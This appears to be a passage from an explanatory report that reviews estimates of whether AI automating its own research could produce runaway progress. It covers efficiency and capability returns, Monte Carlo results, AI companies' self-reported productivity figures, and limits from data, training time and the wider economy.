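### Data, difficult tasks and training runs

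According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies partly avoid this limit by letting models produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change a program, run it and check whether the change improved it. It suits biology less because feedback from living things is slow and expensive to get.

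Some research tasks may resist automation. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues rely on Davidson and colleagues' result that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, but they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

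Training runs can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks, so a three-month run would finish with methods more than six doublings out of date. By Ord's theorem, a fixed delay in every cycle rules out growth to infinity in finite time but still allows very fast growth. Developers could shorten the delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to train faster instead of training larger models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could shorten it.

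### Capability and efficiency

Most estimates of r treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli instead models AI research as many complementary tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on them.

Neither efficiency nor capability is enough alone. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and σ between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Even with unlimited efficiency, research could increase only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. Now suppose AI can do every task, but the chips can run only the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. A company with 1,000 human researchers could at most double its research. More capability would spread the same chips over more tasks without adding workers.

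An explosion therefore requires two returns above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles. Staff at AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. In logarithms,

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. A parameter of 1.31 expresses this, and

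capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Capability seems to have a comfortable margin, but METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble the way researchers spend their time.

The efficiency return has almost no margin. The 2.5-fold yearly improvement combines four estimates, which would give very different returns separately:

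| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models, at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate for running models is the most relevant, because the compute needed to run them determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. However, it is based on a small set of models over about a year and a half.

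Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The 95 percent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. In 49 percent of the simulations, both returns exceed 1. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

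The model leaves out compute for experiments, and Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort. With the mix of staff and compute that Ho and Whitfill found at OpenAI, the efficiency return would be 0.80 instead of 1.07. But the model could also understate the feedback, because an AI system with better judgment than any human about what to research counts only as an efficiency gain on that task, and because the model never reaches full automation.

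### What AI companies report about themselves

The companies that build AI systems have the best data on how much these systems speed up research. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures they have published, all of them self-reported:

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
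| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | About 1% (early 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | How often AI makes a better research decision than a person | 50% (models released in 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | Level six months earlier | 100 times as high (July 2026) |

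None of these figures measures research speed. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, research would only become twice as fast. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, but they estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold in a survey for the company's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may also misjudge such gains, and a METR study from early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

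Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for work that AI completes with little supervision allows a rough check on the capability return. The remaining share of work fell from about 99 to 74 percent in roughly half a year, a rate that would cut it by about half in a year. Tadepalli's figures imply that the share of tasks only people can do falls by 92 percent a year when the number of chips is also growing. Using Anthropic's rate instead would lower the capability return from 3.45 to between 0.8 and 1. The two measures differ, because AI may be able to do a task long before a company lets it work with little supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Still, the comparison makes the wide margin for capability look less secure.

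### The gain from one more point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, then add the results. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, existing technology contributes 0.2 to the discovery of new technology and automated researchers contribute 0.6. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows.

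Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. For a sense of its units, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Doubling the compute used for training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also set r to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

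r × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

rise in research effort per point > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

So each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no speed-up with the first model and accept the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's survey for the second. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up.

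Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. With METR's survey, each point would be worth only 2 to 4 percent. Also, the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point was probably rising over the period. If the first eight points had brought no speed-up and the last eight had brought all of it, each of the last eight would have brought a 19 percent speed-up, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining over this period, but do not rule out that it soon could be.

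The threshold is no more certain than r. One estimate they list, which counts improvements at every stage of development, puts software efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a 9 percent gain would exceed it. If research inputs have also grown more than threefold a year, as OpenAI's hundredfold rise in AI coding suggests, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

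### Faster AI progress without faster economic growth

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow AI capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy, including in nursing, construction and management. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the software loop, in which AI improves AI, to accelerate.

They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. It takes longer to find out whether a treatment works or a customer is satisfied. Progress could therefore be very fast in software and mathematics and slow elsewhere. Fast progress could also spread to other areas, for example if narrow AI research led to models that can learn new skills from very few examples while in use.

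Weak links can limit how much even broad progress raises GDP, as in the earlier example where unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 50 percent.

AI's measured effect on the economy is small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which is less than 0.3 percent a year. Some of the benefit may not be counted in GDP, since people would want far more money to give up AI chatbots than companies earn from the chatbots. But the survey answers are much better evidence about the present than about an economy with far more capable AI.

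AI companies can buy more chips without waiting for GDP to grow, because their revenue has roughly tripled each year and investors provide most of the money they spend. At 9 percent per point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If each additional point also raised an AI developer's budget by about 7 percent, and its stock of training chips eventually grew in proportion, the two loops would have a combined strength of 1. We can't tell from revenue growth whether this is happening, because much of that growth comes from new customers for existing abilities. The loop through chip purchases also depends on permission to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.
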